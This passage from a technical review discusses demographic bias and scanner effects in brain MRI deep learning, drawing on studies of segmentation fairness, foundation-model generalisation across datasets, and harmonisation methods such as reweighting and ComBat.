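Ioannou, Chockler and colleagues looked for similar gaps in ADNI in *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation* (2022). They trained a network called FastSurferCNN to outline 78 brain regions. Each training run used 140 White participants, and the share of women varied between runs. To test for ethnic differences, they used four groups of 36: White women, White men, Black women and Black men. The groups had similar ages, diagnoses, scanner makes and field strengths.

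Most differences in the overall score were not significant, although some differences for Black women were. The gaps were clearer in individual regions, where scores for Black women were up to 0.078 lower than for White women when the network was trained on White women, and up to 0.087 lower when it was trained on White men. No region had a significantly higher score in Black participants of either sex.

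The sex of the people in the training set also affected the scores. For White women, 53 of the 78 regions had significantly lower scores when the network had trained only on men than when it had trained only on women. For White men, training only on women significantly lowered the score in 36 regions. The largest drops were about 0.04. Ioannou and colleagues did not correct for testing so many regions, but at their threshold of 0.01, chance would produce about one false result in 78 tests, so it can't account for 53 or 36.

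The reference outlines are a more serious weakness. ADNI has few expert-drawn outlines of Black participants' brains, so the study used outlines from another program, MALPEM. If MALPEM is less accurate on Black women's brains, a low score could reflect MALPEM's errors rather than the network's. The network could also reproduce those errors and get a high score for them.

*Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using outlines that a neuroanatomist had drawn by hand. The trade-off was a much narrower study, which covers one small structure, the nucleus accumbens, in healthy Americans aged 22 to 35 from the Human Connectome Project.

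They trained each of four methods separately on about 30 people from a single group (Black women, Black men, White women or White men), then tested it on 78 people from all four groups. Three of the methods were neural networks. The fourth, ANTs, is an older method that takes ten brain scans an expert has already outlined, warps each to fit the new scan, and combines the ten outlines by a weighted vote.

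| Method | Change in Dice when training and test participants were of the same race, right side | Left side |
|---|---|---|
| ANTs | +0.021 | +0.022 |
| UNesT | +0.008 | +0.011 |
| CoTr | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| nnU-Net | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The changes for ANTs were clearly significant, while those for UNesT were borderline on the right and significant on the left. Training on people of the same sex made no significant difference with any method. nnU-Net may have done well because it randomly rotates, rescales and blurs its training images, which makes it harder for the model to rely on details of a few brains. But nnU-Net had a large performance gap between ethnic groups on heart scans, so its success here doesn't show that it is fair in general.

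The ADNI study's reference outlines came from MALPEM, which, like ANTs, copies outlines from a set of already labelled brains. If MALPEM is similarly sensitive to whose brains are in the set, the reference outlines could well differ in quality between Black and White participants.

Danaee and colleagues also compared the volumes each method measured. In the hand-drawn outlines, the size of the nucleus accumbens differed significantly between Black and White participants. The difference was not significant with the automatic methods, except on one side of the brain with one version of CoTr. This was true even of nnU-Net, whose Dice scores did not depend on race. The difference between men and women was still present with most versions of the models.

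A researcher using these models to study ethnic differences in this structure could therefore miss a real difference. Here the comparison of volumes was biased even though the Dice scores were nearly equal, whereas with the heart scans the Dice scores differed but the clinical measurements showed no clear bias. Developers therefore need to check the measurement that doctors or researchers will use.

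### Recognising race and sex in brain scans

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara and colleagues trained two kinds of network to identify race and sex from brain scans in ADNI, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project. F1 scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 for identifying each sex and from 0.77 to 0.93 for identifying Black participants. The lowest score was in ADNI, which had only 85 Black people in this analysis.

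They then tested whether a network would use this information when diagnosing Alzheimer's. They built ADNI training sets in which sex was linked to the diagnosis, and test sets in which the link was reversed. Networks trained on these sets were significantly less accurate than networks trained on ordinary mixes. Linking race to the diagnosis also reduced accuracy, but by less.

Achara and colleagues had so few Black participants that they could build only one training set for race, with a mild skew, whereas they built two for sex. The weaker result for race therefore does not show that models are less likely to use race as a shortcut.

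They also ranked brain regions by their influence on each network, to test whether the regions that gained influence under skewed training were the ones that identify sex or race. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.85 for sex and 0.08 to 0.32 for race. Part of this correlation is automatic, because they compared both rankings with the same baseline. In a test that allowed for this, the correlation remained significant in both networks for one of the two sex experiments, and in one network for race.

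These training sets were skewed on purpose, so the experiment shows that a network can learn such a shortcut, but not how much harm an ordinary ADNI training set does.

Cropping heart scans removes most of the information about race, but there is no such easy solution for brain scans. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) separated each brain scan into two parts, one describing anatomy and the other describing the contrast that the scanner and its settings produce. A network trained on all three datasets together identified race with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 from the original scans, 0.93 from anatomy and 0.68 from contrast.

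Predictions from image contrast mostly failed when models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, often falling to chance. Predictions from anatomy still worked, with scores of 0.82 to 0.99. Adjusting images for scanner differences is therefore unlikely to remove the information, and removing anatomical differences could also remove signs of disease. However, anatomy and contrast were not fully separated, because the anatomy images still carried some information about the scanner.

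### Evidence that the gaps are small or avoidable

*Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training* (Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos, 2022) provides the main contrary evidence. It pooled data from 1,596 people in ADNI, AIBL and the Penn Memory Center in Philadelphia, about half of them with Alzheimer's. Its models used the volumes of 145 brain regions instead of whole scans.

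A simple neural network had an AUC of 0.924, but was significantly more accurate for women than for men, and less accurate for people over 80. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between ethnic groups. Wang and colleagues then prepared the data more carefully, for example by rescaling uneven measurements and marking missing values instead of discarding them. They also tuned and combined several kinds of model. The AUC rose to 0.935, and differences by sex, age, race and study were not significant.

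Careful data preparation seems to have mattered more than tuning. The network had no significant gaps when its data was well prepared and it had little tuning, although its AUC was only 0.896. The gaps by sex and age remained when it was thoroughly tuned but its data was poorly prepared.

This is good evidence that some gaps come from avoidable mistakes, but much weaker evidence that no gaps remain. The statistical test compared AUCs from only five test sets, so even a large difference could fail to reach significance. In the network with well-prepared data, the effect size for sex was 0.69, where 0.4 counts as large, yet the p-value was 0.086. The effect size for race was only 0.06.

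The ethnic comparison also included only about 140 Black and 24 Asian participants, so each test set had around five Asian people. More than three quarters of the Black participants came from the Penn clinic, which makes it hard to separate the effect of race from the effects of that clinic's patients and scanner. All the tests used people from the same datasets as the training data.

Evidence from brain age research is mixed. *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction* trained a network on 1,215 scans from CamCAN and IXI and tested it on 42,786 UK Biobank participants. The network's errors differed significantly between Black and White people, between Black and Asian people, and between men and women. With this many participants, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

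The sex gap in Juglan and colleagues' model was small. The model was trained on UK Biobank, where its average error was 2.56 years for women and 2.77 for men. In Dallas, the gap reversed, with errors of 4.85 years for women and 4.62 for men. The increase in error between the two cohorts was roughly ten times the difference between the sexes.

### How many patients a fair comparison needs

A test with very few people from a minority group can miss a serious gap or suggest one that isn't there. One result in Danaee and colleagues' study may be a false alarm. When they gave ANTs more labelled brains to copy from, its results became less equal, and they conclude that balancing the set does not necessarily make this method fairer. But White women's scores, the lowest of the four groups, had a standard deviation of 0.18, about four times that of the others. A complete failure on one of the 19 White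 women, with normal results on the rest, would produce almost exactly these figures.

ADNI enrolled only 17 Black people with dementia, so the greater risk there is missing a real gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a classifier detects dementia in 80% of the White patients who have it and 70% of the Black patients who have it. A researcher would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual significance level. With 17 Black patients, the margin of error on their detection rate alone would be more than 20 percentage points either way.

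## Do foundation models trained on many datasets avoid the problem?

Foundation models trained on many datasets do not reliably avoid the problem. In a test on 17 public datasets, two models pretrained on scans of many organs worked better on new brain datasets than the others, but they still lost about a quarter of their accuracy, even on a simple task. Two brain-specific models did little better than an untrained network. Tests on African scans found no consistent disadvantage for foundation models, although the datasets were small. There is clearer evidence for losses from scanners and image processing than from differences in ancestry.

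A foundation model converts each scan into a list of numbers called features, usually a few hundred to about 2,000. Researchers often freeze the model, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a simple classifier on the features. This takes little computation and few labelled scans. But a classifier trained at one hospital will work at another only if the features represent both hospitals' scans in a similar way.

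Two models appear in most of the experiments below. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, trained and validated BrainIAC on nearly 49,000 brain scans, and it outperformed models built for single tasks, according to the group's *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*. 3DINO was trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, including MRI, PET and computed tomography (CT, which uses X-rays).

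### African scans compared with American and Dutch ones

*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compared four foundation models on two tasks. The first was distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people, using T1-weighted scans of 50 people in Nigeria and 97 in OASIS-4, an American clinical cohort. The second was outlining brain tumours in BraTS-Africa, a public collection of 146 cases from hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa, and in 150 cases from the Netherlands.

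For the dementia task, they froze each model, trained a classifier on half the people in a dataset and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with five random splits. For the tumour task, they froze BrainIAC and 3DINO and trained a new component to outline the tumour, again using half of each dataset.

The other two models, MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2, outlined tumours without retraining. They need a prompt, here a box around the tumour on one slice, and then follow the tumour through the other slices. The table also includes ordinary networks that the researchers trained from scratch. The tumour scores are for FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that darkens fluid and makes many lesions stand out.

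| Model | Dementia AUC, Nigeria | Dementia AUC, US | Tumour Dice, Africa | Tumour Dice, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| BrainIAC | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 3DINO | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MedSAM2 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Medical-SAM2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

BrainIAC scored slightly higher on the African data in both tasks, while 3DINO and Medical-SAM2 scored lower in both. MedSAM2 did worse on the Nigerian dementia scans but better on the African tumours. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that most of the models have no built-in bias against African cohorts. If African brains or scans were harder for foundation models in general, all four should have done worse on them. However, Medical-SAM2 scored 0.13 lower on the African tumours, a large gap that Mouheb and colleagues do not explain.

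Mouheb and colleagues think the amount of training data matters more than where the scans come from. When they added 625 Dutch cases to the training data, the Dutch tumour score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for the network trained from scratch, from 0.62 to 0.80 for BrainIAC and from 0.78 to 0.82 for 3DINO. With similar amounts of training data, the African and Dutch scores for these three had differed by at most 0.07. This shows that adding data can raise a score by more than that gap. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, though, because the African and Dutch datasets were then about the same size. The researchers also had no extra African scans, so they couldn't repeat the experiment with African data.

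The dementia result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Each Nigerian test set had about 25 people, and the AUC of the network trained from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five splits. The Nigerian patients and healthy volunteers also differed substantially in age, so a model could have separated them partly by recognising older brains. This age difference could explain why some models seemed to do better in Nigeria than in the United States.

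The study also doesn't show what would happen if a Nigerian clinic used a dementia classifier trained on Americans, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each country. Only the tumour results for MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2 come from models used without retraining, and Mouheb and colleagues gave those models a box around the tumour, taken from an expert's outline. In a clinic, somebody would have to find the tumour and draw the box.

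This difference in method may explain why earlier research was less encouraging. Mouheb and colleagues cite Adewole and colleagues' 2025 BraTS-Africa paper as evidence that models trained on standard datasets often do worse on African scans, but those models had not been adapted to African data. The two findings are compatible because a model can lose accuracy when a hospital first uses it and regain much of that accuracy after training on local scans.

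Losses of this kind also occur outside Africa. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026) reviewed 117 experimental studies and found reported drops of 2.5 to 15 percentage points on scans from a new source. It rated only 21 of them as having a low risk of bias in external validation. A drop on BraTS-Africa could therefore reflect its mixed protocols and image quality, the kinds of tumour in it, or the patients themselves. BraTS-Africa does not report age or sex, which makes these causes harder to separate.

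### The same brains on different scanners

A more direct way to measure the effect of equipment is to scan the same people on several machines. *Cross-Scanner Reliability of Brain MRI Foundation Model Embeddings* (Navarro-González and colleagues, 2026) compares scans of 20 people from eight scanners. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) reports that models trained on anatomical information or people's ages gave stable features, but that self-supervised models (which learn without labels), including BrainIAC, did not. *Site effects persist in MRI foundation models* (Navarro, Aja-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) also reports that BrainIAC's features retain differences between sites.

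The models' training may explain this result. A person's age is the same whichever scanner is used, so a model trained to predict age does better if it ignores the scanner. BrainIAC instead learned to match altered copies of the same scan and tell them apart from other scans. Both copies carry traces of the same scanner, which can help the model match them.

The study's data probably came from ON-Harmony, a public dataset with the same numbers of people and scanners. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes scans of 20 healthy people on six of eight 3T machines in Oxford and Nottingham, made by Siemens, Philips and GE. Nine people also had five extra scans on one of the machines, which shows how much results vary between sessions when the person and scanner stay the same. Because every machine was 3T, the dataset can't show how results change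 when a person moves to a 1.5T scanner.

Eleven of the 20 people have since had scans at a UK Biobank centre in Stockport, according to *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026). Researchers could use these scans to measure how much a model's output changes when the same person is scanned on a UK Biobank scanner and on a hospital scanner. The tests of UK Biobank-trained models on IXI could not measure this because both the people and the scanners were different.

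A similar experiment found that brain-age models differ widely in how consistent their estimates are across scanners. *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* compares three public models on scans from a GE machine and two Siemens machines. When the same machine scanned a person twice, all three models had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) above 0.94. The brainageR model also scored above 0.93 for every pair of machines. DeepBrainNet scored 0.97 between the two Siemens machines, but only 0.61 and 0.63 between the GE machine and each Siemens machine.

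The scores between scanners don't measure constant differences. If one scanner added three years to everyone's estimated age, the score could still be 1. A high score therefore shows that two scanners rank people similarly, but a clinic that compares a patient's brain age with a norm from another scanner could be wrong by several years.

### Simulated scanner faults

Researchers can also alter a scan on a computer, which changes the image while the brain stays the same. In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026), Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi added seven kinds of fault to scans from BraTS-Africa, including noise, blurring, uneven brightness and ghosting (faint displaced copies of the image), each at five settings. They then checked whether scans that had similar features before the change still did afterwards.

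3DINO was the most stable of the five models, while BrainIAC was highly sensitive to several faults. NeuroVFM was in between, despite pretraining on 5.24 million volumes, about 50 times as many as 3DINO. More pretraining data did not guarantee more stable features. The models also differed in design and training method, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these made 3DINO more stable.

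A change in features does not always cause an equally large error in the final result. Mielcarz and colleagues ran a separate tumour-outlining model on the same altered scans. Ghosting and noise affected its outlines most, but these only partly overlapped with the faults that most changed the foundation models' features. The researchers chose the strength of each fault by eye, so the experiment doesn't show how often hospital scans are this poor.

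Experiments on the same brains show that equipment alone can change a model's output, but they don't rule out an effect of differences between people. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* cites Yamashita and colleagues (2019), who separated the two effects in brain-activity scans by using scans of the same people at several sites. Differences in equipment and differences in the people each site recruited were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

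### What pretraining on UK Biobank adds

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* tested a model trained on about 41,000 UK Biobank scans. The test data came from ABIDE, a collection of autism studies from several centres. A simple classifier used the model's features to predict which of six centres had scanned each of 546 people. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The information that identifies the scanner was already in the images, and pretraining neither created nor removed it. An untrained copy of the model with random parameters scored 0.96, and scans reduced to 12 by 12 by 12 voxels scored 0.95 without any model.

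The centres had also scanned different people, which could have helped the classifier. But after the features were adjusted for age, sex and diagnosis, the scores were still at least 95% of their original values. ABIDE has no repeat scans of the same people at different centres, so unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved, could still have contributed to the scores.

Pretraining also did not clearly improve predictions of age, sex or autism. The study compared the UK Biobank model and a model pretrained on CT scans with the untrained copy, on these three labels at five depths in the network. The pretrained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in only one of the 30 comparisons, while the untrained copy was ahead by that much in nine. But all the models predicted these labels poorly, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. A single random split of the data gave five apparent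 advantages for pretraining, most of which disappeared when the study averaged results over 50 splits.

Models of brain activity have a similar problem. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that harmonising the models' features can reduce differences between groups of scans but does not necessarily make signs of disease easier to detect.

### Seventeen datasets, one held out at a time

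Luu and Tuchinov tested whether frozen features from one set of datasets work on another, and examined why they often fail. They used 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets covering tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy people. The datasets included IXI and African tumour scans, but not UK Biobank or ADNI.

They compared eight representations, or ways of turning a scan into features. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on the features from 16 of the 17 datasets to recognise the type of scan, then tested it on the remaining dataset. They repeated this until they had tested on every dataset. The scan types were T1-weighted, T1-weighted after an injection of contrast agent, T2-weighted and FLAIR.

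The table gives the average balanced accuracy for the ten datasets with more than one type of scan. Guessing among the four types would score 0.25. The third column shows results when the classifier was trained on some people in a dataset and tested on others in the same dataset.

| Representation | Pretraining | Within a dataset | On an unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image statistics | None | 0.85 | 0.44 |
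| Untrained network | None | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet | MRI and CT, with labels | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI with artificially varied contrast and resolution | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D | About 22,000 CT and MRI scans | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO | About 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Every representation contained enough information to distinguish the types of scan within a dataset. On an unseen dataset, however, neither BrainIAC nor BrainFM was significantly better than the untrained network. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat that network on all ten datasets, but a classifier that is right about 70% of the time would still be unreliable for this task.

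3DINO's advantage came partly from how it scales the brightness of each scan. When Luu and Tuchinov switched it to the scaling they used for most of the other networks, its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.62. When they switched MedicalNet to the kind of scaling 3DINO uses, MedicalNet's accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.60, above both brain-specific models. Pretraining still mattered, because a version of 3DINO with random parameters scored only 0.50.

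They also checked whether the brain-specific models did badly because their training images had the skull removed, while half the test datasets still included it. On the five test datasets with several types of scan and the skull removed, BrainIAC scored 0.55 and BrainFM 0.64, compared with 0.81 for 3DINO and 0.75 for SAM-Med3D. The mismatch may have hurt BrainFM, but it doesn't explain most of the difference.

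Luu and Tuchinov suggest that models learn to describe contrast consistently if they see many scanners and protocols during pretraining. They compared only two broad and two brain-specific models, so they treat this as a hypothesis. A brain-only model could also learn from varied scanners. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained one such model, BrainDINO, on about 6.6 million image slices from 20 brain datasets. *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks* reports that its frozen features work for a range of clinical tasks, but Luu and Tuchinov did not include it in their comparison. Testing it in the same way would help show whether scans of other organs are necessary or whether varied brain scans are enough.

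Training a model on datasets one after another can also make it perform worse on the earlier ones. Mamalakis and colleagues reduced this problem in Alcmaeon by protecting the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier data. Without enough protection, training on tumour scans made the model worse at reconstructing the other kinds of scan it was trained on earlier.

### Why the features did not carry over

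One possible explanation is that the classifier relies on features that reveal which dataset a scan came from, instead of the type of scan. All eight representations identified the dataset well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95. But 3DINO was the best both at this and at recognising scan types in a new dataset. Its untrained version was the worst at identifying the dataset, at 0.79, yet it did poorly on new data. A model can therefore encode the source of a scan and still describe its content in a way that works on other datasets.

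Alternatively, each dataset might shift all the features by a fixed amount, as a brighter scanner could. Subtracting each dataset's average features should then fix the problem. Luu and Tuchinov tried this, including a version that corrected for unequal numbers of each type of scan, but it made no significant difference to any representation.

Their preferred explanation is that the difference between types of scan takes a different form in each dataset. Suppose a model produces only two features. At hospital A, T2-weighted scans score two points higher than T1-weighted scans on feature 1, but the two types score the same on feature 2. At hospital B, T2-weighted scans score two points higher on feature 2, but the two types score the same on feature 1. A classifier can separate the types perfectly at either hospital. But one trained at hospital A will use only feature 1, so it will do no better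 than chance at hospital B. Subtracting each hospital's average doesn't help, because the types still differ only on feature 1 at hospital A and only on feature 2 at hospital B.

Luu and Tuchinov measure this with a direction-consistency score. For each dataset *d* and type of scan *m*, they calculate how the average features for that type differ from the centre of the dataset:

o(d, m) = μ(d, m) − c(d)

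Here μ(d, m) is the average of the features for type *m*, and c(d) is the average of those averages, so each type counts equally. The result is an arrow from the centre of the dataset towards that type of scan. For the held-out dataset *h*, the score is:

C(h) = average over all types m in h of cos[o(h, m), ō(m)]

The term ō(m) is the average arrow for type *m* in the training datasets that contain it. The cosine is 1 if two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example of the two hospitals, the score is 0.

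The average score was 0.11 to 0.21 for the four baseline representations, 0.30 for BrainFM, 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D. The classifier tended to be more accurate on datasets with more consistent directions. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.60 across all combinations of representation and held-out dataset, including three control versions.

BrainIAC is an exception, with a consistency score of 0.46 but an accuracy of only 0.50 on unseen data. Its arrows pointed in similar directions across datasets, but they were short compared with the variation among scans of the same type. The groups therefore overlapped, which makes them hard to separate even if the classifier uses the right direction.

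The correlation is partly built into the method, because the score uses the correct labels from the held-out dataset. Luu and Tuchinov therefore also calculated consistency from the training datasets alone. Representations that scored higher on this version still tended to be more accurate on unseen data, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the comparison included only 11 representations and controls. Their explanation fits the results better than the two alternatives, but it leaves much of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

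A hospital that has no labels could use a third version of the score, which sorts its scans into clusters and compares the clusters with the training data. For a given representation, the average correlation between this score and accuracy on each new dataset was 0.37. The correlation for the classifier's confidence was only 0.03, so confidence was little help in predicting whether the classifier would work on a new dataset.

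### Why erasing the dataset signal did not help

If features contain unwanted information about the dataset, it seems natural to remove it. Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods:

- INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to identify the dataset, removes the directions the classifier relied on, and repeats.
- LEACE calculates which directions identify the dataset and removes them in one step, changing the features as little as possible.
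- CORAL adjusts each dataset's features so that their averages and correlations match those of the training data.
- Adversarial training uses a small network to alter the features until a second network can no longer identify the dataset.

None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved recognition of scan types in a new dataset. Almost all made it worse, seven of them significantly. The methods did remove information about which dataset a scan came from. For the seven neural networks, LEACE cut the accuracy of identifying the dataset from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26, where guessing would score 0.06.

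But information about the dataset overlaps with information about the type of scan. In the example above, suppose hospital A does mostly T2-weighted scans and hospital B does equal numbers of both types. A high value on feature 1 is then a clue that a scan came from hospital A. Removing feature 1 hides which hospital a scan came from, but also removes the only difference between hospital A's two types of scan.

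The same effect appears in the real data. LEACE lowered accuracy at recognising scan types within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05. The uneven mix of scans probably contributed, since six of the 17 datasets had only T1-weighted scans and one had only FLAIR. Knowing that a scan came from one of these datasets is enough to know its type, so removing information about the dataset tends to remove some information about the scan type too.

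CORAL fails for a different reason. It can shift and reshape the distribution of features from each dataset, but it doesn't take into account which scans are T1-weighted and which are T2-weighted, so it can't align the feature directions for each type.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* found that removing site information harmed the outlining of brain regions even more. Removing it at all five stages of the UK Biobank model cut the Dice score at new sites from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing random directions left the score at 0.83. Removing site information at the last stage alone did no harm. For predicting a single label, such as sex or autism, neither INLP nor ComBat, a common harmonisation method, significantly improved results at new sites.

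Scans of the same people on different machines could make correction easier, because any difference larger than normal variation must come from the equipment. Luu and Tuchinov note that correction has worked with these paired scans. Most public datasets don't have them, so the researchers recommend adapting the model with some labelled local data instead.

### From scan type to sex and disease

Luu and Tuchinov chose the type of scan as their main label because it was the only label available for every scan in all 17 datasets. Few of the datasets cover the same disease, so a classifier could not learn to diagnose a disease from 16 of them and be tested on the remaining one. Predicting the type of scan has little medical value, because hospitals normally know it already.

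This test does, however, help separate the effects of people from those of machines. A person's ancestry or education has no bearing on whether a scan is T1-weighted or T2-weighted, so the losses are much more likely to come from scanners, settings, image processing and visible disease, such as tumours, than from the social or ethnic make-up of the datasets.

The researchers also tested how well the models could predict sex, which ten of the datasets recorded. On unseen datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, where guessing would score 0.50. 3DINO scored 0.65, almost the same as the untrained network's 0.64, and SAM-Med3D was only slightly better at 0.69. Broad pretraining seems to have helped the models represent image contrast consistently, but it helped much less with the subtler anatomical differences between the sexes. Dementia also changes anatomy, so success at identifying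 scan types is weak evidence that a model will diagnose dementia well in a new place.

With simple image statistics, correction worked better for sex than for scan types. CORAL raised their accuracy at predicting sex from 0.51 to 0.65, because part of their failure came from a shift that affected each dataset as a whole. It did not significantly improve any of the neural networks.

Broad pretraining does not always prevent drops in diagnostic performance either. Lu and colleagues' Alzheimer's network was trained on data from more than 200 sites but still performed worse on participants in Beijing, probably because they were younger.

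BrainIAC did poorly on Luu and Tuchinov's unseen datasets but matched the best model on the Nigerian dementia scans, where Mouheb and colleagues had trained a new classifier on local patients. A hospital with some labelled scans may therefore get good results from a model whose classifiers don't work when moved between hospitals. Without labelled scans, a hospital would have to rely on a classifier from elsewhere and would also find it harder to tell if that classifier was failing.

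## Can reweighting, harmonisation or local retraining repair the loss?

Reweighting, harmonisation and local retraining can repair part of the loss. The clearest evidence is for retraining on local scans, which has reduced errors, sometimes with fewer than 100 scans. Training on artificial images can also make a model much less sensitive to scan settings. Harmonisation, which adjusts images or measurements to remove differences between scanners or sites, works best when the sites have scanned similar people. Reweighting corrects many of the associations that UK Biobank's recruitment distorted, but it can't provide data on types of people who were never scanned.

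### Selection weights

A selection weight makes each participant stand for similar people who stayed away:

weight = 1 ÷ estimated chance of taking part

In the earlier example of 100,000 people, 20% of the educated and healthy group took part, but 2% of the less educated and unhealthy group did. Participants from these groups get weights of 5 and 50, and those from the other two groups get 10. Each group then counts as 25,000 people, as it does in the population, and the false association between education and health disappears.

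The results become less precise, because they now depend heavily on the 500 people with a weight of 50. If the weights are rescaled to average 1, the effective sample size is:

n ÷ (1 + variance of the weights)

This is roughly the size of a representative sample that would give equally precise results. In the example, it is about 5,300 for the 10,500 participants.

van Alten and colleagues estimated the weights for UK Biobank by comparing 491,268 members with 687,491 census records from the population it had invited. Their model used ten characteristics, including age, education, employment, region and self-reported health. Weighting raised the share of members in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure of 9.3%. On average, it removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no traits and 78% in the others. The effective sample size fell to 32% of the original, or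 about 157,000 people.

These tests used traits that went into the weights, so they probably overstate the benefit for other traits. When van Alten and colleagues left both traits in an association out of the weighting model, the average reduction in bias for yes-or-no traits fell from 87% to 69%. The 69% figure is a better guide to how well the weights might work for something the census doesn't record, such as the volume of a brain region.

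The weights also cover only the decision to join UK Biobank, not the later decision to have a scan. A member who had a 5% chance of joining and then a 10% chance of being scanned had an overall chance of 0.5%, so the right weight is 200 instead of 20. The chance of being scanned is easier to estimate than the chance of joining, because UK Biobank has health data on the members who never had a scan.

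Reweighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the data altogether. UK Biobank has scanned nobody under 40, so it has no scans from that age group to weight. Reweighting is also limited for very small groups. Giving ADNI's 17 Black participants with dementia a larger weight would make errors on them count for more during training, but the model would still be trained on only 17 such people.

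Schoeler and colleagues produced weights from 0.02 to 50, with an average of 1, so an error in one person's data could count as much as errors in the data of 50 people with average weights. They also excluded 28,371 members who identified as non-white, so a researcher who used these weights would have no ethnic minority participants.

Unmeasured differences are harder to detect. If only people with mild diabetes volunteer, weighting can correct the proportion of people with diabetes, but all of them will still have mild disease. UK Biobank's scanned heart patients may be an example.

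Researchers can't estimate weights for IXI, because nobody has published who declined to take part. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* describes an alternative, which is to calculate how much a result changes over a range of plausible weights. Suppose 10% of a sample has a disease, and people with it were between half as likely and just as likely to take part as people without it. The true share of the population with the disease is then between 10% and 18%.

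All this evidence is about averages and associations, so it doesn't show that weighted training would make an imaging model more accurate elsewhere. In the heart-scan experiment with 15 Black participants, weighting the errors slightly widened the accuracy gap, whereas oversampling almost closed it.

### ComBat

ComBat harmonises measurements, such as the volume of a brain region, instead of images. It came from genetics, according to Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*. For one person's measurement *y*, the model is:

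y = α + xβ + γ + δε

Here α is a baseline shared by all sites, and xβ is the effect of traits such as age and sex. The site shift γ raises or lowers every measurement at a site, and the site scale δ stretches or shrinks the differences between people there. The last term, ε, is the person's own deviation from what the model expects. ComBat estimates these values and then removes the site's shift and scale:

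adjusted y = (y − α − xβ − γ) ÷ δ + α + xβ

Suppose people of a certain age and sex have an average hippocampus volume of 4.0 ml, and one site's scanner adds 0.3 ml and makes differences between people 1.5 times as large. ComBat would adjust a measurement of 4.9 ml from that site to (4.9 − 4.0 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5 + 4.0, or 4.4 ml. It also combines information across brain regions, which makes its estimates steadier at sites with few people.

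Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, tested ComBat on white matter measurements from 441 healthy people in CamCAN. They altered some of the data by known amounts and checked how well ComBat reversed the changes. It worked reasonably well with 16 to 32 people per site if their ages spanned at least 40 years. With a span of 10 or 20 years, it often failed on people it had not been fitted to. It also failed if the measurement changed with age much faster at one site than at another, because ComBat uses the same age coefficient (β) for every site.

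IXI easily meets the 40-year guideline and UK Biobank's scanned members only just meet it, but ADNI does not. *Fed-ComBat* (2026) gives the ages of ADNI's Alzheimer's patients as 55 to 91, and participants at the one ADNI site in Jodoin and colleagues' study were 61 to 90.

That site had 100 healthy participants, 28 with MCI and 24 with Alzheimer's disease. When Jodoin and colleagues estimated the site's shift and scale from the healthy participants alone, the patients still stood out after the correction. When they included the patients in the estimate, ComBat moved the patients' measurements into the normal range, which would hide the disease from a diagnostic model.

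They therefore recommend estimating the correction from healthy people only, but a hospital may not know who is healthy when it scans them. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) first filters out unusual cases. It compared ten filtering strategies across six neurological conditions, and a small neural network gave the most consistent results.

### When site and population coincide

ComBat has particular trouble with cohorts such as IXI and ADNI, whose participants have average ages of about 49 and 75. Suppose everyone in each cohort was exactly the average age, and the hippocampus was 0.52 ml smaller in ADNI. The data would then give one equation with two unknowns:

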